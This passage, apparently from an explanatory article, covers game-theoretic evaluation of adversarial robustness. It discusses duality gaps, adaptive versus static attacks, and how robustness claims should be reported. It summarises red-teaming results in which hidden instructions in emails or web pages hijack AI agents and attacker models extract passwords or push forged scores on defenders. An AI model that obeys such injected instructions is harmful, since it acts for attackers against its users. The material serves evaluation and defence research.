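The gap was also zero when attack A was the only known attack, because defence 1 kept the rate at 10% in either order. As the list of attacks grew, the gap went from 0 to 40 points and back to 0. Adding an attack never lowers either of the two values. The developer's 40% remains correct for attacks A and B, but an attacker with C can achieve twice that rate.

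In *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022), Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues solved a larger table of this kind for image classifiers. They measured each defence against each attack and used linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the best probabilities. Attacks made for one defence fooled another only about 22% of the time on average, so mixing defences could help a lot. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the worst attack was 45% for the best single defence and 63% for the mixture. The mixture could also let several networks vote, so not all of the gain came from randomising.

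Rathbun and colleagues considered the full game, with every possible attack and classifier, too hard to compute, so the 63% covers only the attacks they listed. A new attack can make a large difference. When they designed one for the voting rule of a defence that could also reject inputs as suspicious, it raised the success rate by 50% over their previous attack on CIFAR-10 and by 85% on Tiny ImageNet, another image collection.

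### Tests in which the attacker adapts

*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) traces the modern demand for adaptive tests to 2018, when Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that a family of defences for image classifiers had seemed robust only because the evaluations were faulty. Nasr and colleagues have since shown the same for language model defences.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured the difference for AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests from early 2025 on a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers then developed new attacks for this model on one set of tasks and tried them on another, where the best succeeded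 81% of the time. The attacks also worked in three other simulated environments, so they exploited weaknesses of the model more than details of the tasks.

Added defences show the same pattern. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that three of the defences that performed best on a static benchmark let through up to 50% of adaptive attacks.

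*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) presents a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and receives the defender's earlier replies and feedback from the scoring program, but the defender starts each round with no memory of earlier rounds. Three models played both roles across 945 battles. The table shows the share of battles that the attacker had won by a given round.

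| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 defends | GPT-5.4 defends | Gemini 2.5 Pro defends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

In the first round the attacker knows nothing about how the defender replies, so this round resembles a static test. The rates were still rising at round 15, where Jain and colleagues stopped to save computation. Their abstract at ICML, a machine-learning conference, gives a range of 8.3% to 19.0% for 15 rounds. Those figures correspond to 121 wins, but the full paper reports 108. The difference of 13 matches the number of battles that ended early on an event that doesn't meet the paper's main criterion for success.

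More rounds also mean more attempts, so the table alone doesn't show that adaptation matters. A separate experiment on three scenarios gave two kinds of attacker the same number of attempts, 15. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 battles, while those who couldn't see them won none. This directly measures how much the defender loses when attackers can observe it, though the experiment was small.

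Jain and colleagues also turned their adaptive attacks into a static test by recording the messages from 62 successful battles and replaying them. The recordings succeeded 67% of the time against the model that the original attacks had beaten, but only 12% of the time against the other models. A collection of attacks that once worked can therefore make a new model look much safer than it would be against an attacker who adapts to it.

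Two of the scenarios resemble the worked table. In one, a coding assistant must not reveal a previous user's password. In the other, an assistant that decides which conference papers to accept must ignore forged review scores. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked each defender 60 times in each scenario, with these success rates:

| Defender | Password | Forged scores |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 63% | 0% |
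| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 20% | 78% |
| **GPT-5.4** | 23% | 2% |

Suppose an attacker can choose between the two scenarios, but a developer must use one model for both. With only Claude and Gemini available, the defender-first value is 63% and the attacker-first value is 20%, a gap of 43 points. Adding GPT-5.4 lowers the defender-first value to 23% and the gap to about 3 points, which is well within the margin of error. Most of the gap came from having too few defenders to choose from, as with the two classifiers on a line. A developer who can use a different model for each task effectively moves second and can reach the attacker-first value of 20% without hiding anything.

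### Estimating a gap

For a large model, nobody can list every attack and defence. Grnarova and colleagues instead estimate the gap of a trained pair by training new opponents:

1. Freeze the defender, train a new attacker against it, and record the loss.
2. Freeze the original attacker, train a new defender against it, and record the loss.
3. Subtract the second loss from the first.

They use separate data for training the original pair, training the new opponents and measuring the losses. Otherwise a new opponent could do well by exploiting chance patterns in the data. To save computation, they start each new opponent from a copy of the one it replaces.

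If the new opponents are poorly trained, the estimated gap is too small. The first loss should be a maximum, so it is too low if the attacker misses the best attack. The second should be a minimum, so it is too high if the defender misses the best defence. Suppose the true losses are 70% and 10%, as for defence 1 and attack A, but the new opponents produce losses of 50% and 15%. The estimated gap is then 35 points instead of 60. The estimate can be negative if a new opponent does worse than the one it replaced.

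Estimating the defender-first value of the whole game is harder because it requires searching over defenders as well as attackers. A weak search for attackers makes the estimate too low, and a weak search for defenders makes it too high.

In some simple games, testers can compare a learned best response with the exact one. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, trained opponents against frozen players by combining reinforcement learning with search. In a simplified form of no-limit poker, their opponent won 69% of the maximum possible amount from a player who always calls, while an older method designed for poker won 99%. Against a player who acts at random, the new method won 99% and the older one 65%. Since no method can exceed the true maximum, a tester can run several and keep the highest result.

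A strong opponent can't replace one trained against the player under test. In Leduc poker, a small test game, a near-optimal player won 0.72 units per game from a learned player, while the exact best response would have won an average of 2.39.

The same concern applies to GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that the attacker succeeded in less than 4% of attempts against GPT-5.6 in scenarios that neither model had trained on. But GPT-5.6 had trained on other attacks by GPT-Red, so the result may not carry over to a new attacker. They also found that attackers trained against a fixed model did well mainly against that model. This specialization is a drawback for a general-purpose attacker, but a tester needs it to estimate the worst case for one finished model.

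### When there is no equilibrium to reach

A pair's gap is a poor guide to training if the game has no equilibrium in single, fixed choices. With the earlier loss −x² + 5xy − y², the defender's best commitment is x = 0, and the attacker's best response is y = 0. This pair's gap is 1, because a new defender facing y = 0 could lower the loss from 0 to −1. No pair has a smaller gap, because the game's gap is also 1.

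An estimate based on gradients can be wrong in the opposite direction. At x = 0 and y = 0, the slope is zero in both directions, so new players that start there never move and the estimated gap is 0. In *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training*, Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues (2020) identified this problem in GANs and proposed nudging each new player in a random direction before training it. In the example, a nudge to x = 0.01 is enough for gradient descent to reach x = 1, which gives the true gap of 1.

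Sidheekh and colleagues treat a positive gap at such a point as a sign that training has failed. This is reasonable if the goal is a Nash equilibrium, but a defender who will commit first should want to stop training at that point.

The same difficulty arises in GANs. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, show that these games may lack even a local Nash equilibrium, and argue that the generator moves first and the discriminator second. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) therefore changes the measure to let the discriminator adjust before the pair is scored, with a penalty for how far it moves. If the penalty is zero, the discriminator is a true follower, and a gap of zero marks a Stackelberg equilibrium. In experiments on three image datasets, the ordinary gap didn't reflect whether training had converged, while the new one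 settled close to zero.

In work presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2022, Ozdaglar, Pattathil and colleagues, in *What is a Good Metric to Study Generalization of Minimax Learners?*, proposed a simpler measure that concerns only the defender:

primal gap of x = max over y of L(x, y) − defender-first value.

The primal gap is how much worse the defender's worst case is than the best achievable worst case. It is zero at the defender's best commitment, whether or not an equilibrium exists. In the example, it is 0 at x = 0. In the first table of success rates, it is 10 points for defence 1 and 0 for defence 2.

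Ozdaglar and colleagues introduced the primal gap to study how well training on a limited sample prepares a defender for new data. The usual check compares the worst-case loss on the sample with the worst-case loss on new data, but it can miss a serious error. In one of their examples, the attacker can exploit random noise in the sample that averages out over the whole population. The defender picks w between 0 and 1. If the noise in the sample has its typical size, the worst-case losses are:

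on the sample: w²/2 − w/2

on the whole population: w²/2 − w

The defender trains on the sample and chooses w = 1/2, where the loss is −1/8, to prepare for an attack that works only on the sample. On the population, this choice gives a loss of −3/8, while w = 1 would have given −1/2, so the primal gap is 1/8. The usual check doesn't reveal this error because the defender's loss is lower on the population than on the sample.

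The primal gap is hard to measure because it requires the defender-first value, which is unknown for most large models. A defence can also have a primal gap of zero and still be unsafe. Once attack C is discovered, both defences have a gap of zero, because neither can keep the success rate below 80%.

### What a robustness claim should state

A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the rules of the game that produced it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore recommends that developers state which attackers they have in mind and what assumptions they make. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* lists static tests as one of several kinds of evidence, alongside red-teaming.

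A claim should start by stating who committed first, that is, whether the attackers could adapt to the final version of the defence. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) states that all its results come from attackers who know the defence they face, except for one defence where an adaptive attack was beyond the budget. The exact version of the system also matters, because a developer who changes a model after a test has moved last, and the old result no longer describes an adaptive attack on the current model. Rando, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that companies often update their models without announcing it, which makes results hard to compare.

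The claim should also state what each side could see. For GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues specify that the attacker could change only one tool response or a set of unprivileged files. It usually saw the user's latest message, and it could query the defender a limited number of times. *0%, 45%, or 99%* cites Kerckhoffs' principle as the limit on what a test may hide from the attacker. Under this principle from cryptography, a system should remain secure when everything about it except the key is public. A random draw can serve as a key because the defender can draw again, but a secret design is harder to replace once it leaks.

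The defender's memory can matter as much as the information available to the attacker. In an experiment by Jain and colleagues, giving the defender a memory of earlier rounds lowered the attacker's success rate from 57% to 31%, with the attacker's instructions unchanged.

Testers need to specify the number of attempts because success rates rise with repetition. In CAISI's tests, the average rate over five harmful tasks rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attempt on every task had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate after 25 attempts would have been almost 100%. Some tasks were evidently much harder than others, so a developer can't calculate the long-run risk from the average first-attempt rate. Real attackers may also make far more attempts than a benchmark allows. A public competition that CAISI helped to analyse drew more than 250,000 attempts against 13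 models.

Finally, a claim should state how much computation the attackers used, including any training. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* also recommends estimating how much effort an attacker would need to get past the safeguards, so that developers can use the estimate when deciding whether to release a model. Timbers and colleagues similarly note that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play has the same worst case as a program that always resigns, but is much harder to exploit. For attacks on images, the size of the allowed change also matters. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) warns that testing at only one size can make a failed attack look like robustness.

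The GPT-5.4 results in Jain and colleagues' benchmark illustrate what a complete claim could include. The model was fixed before the attacks began. Three named models attacked it, each with up to 15 attempts per battle, and they saw every earlier reply and the scoring program's feedback. They won 9.5% of battles, and the rate was still rising at the last round. Jain and colleagues didn't record the computation used, but they later estimated it from the transcripts at about 116,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per battle across the whole benchmark.
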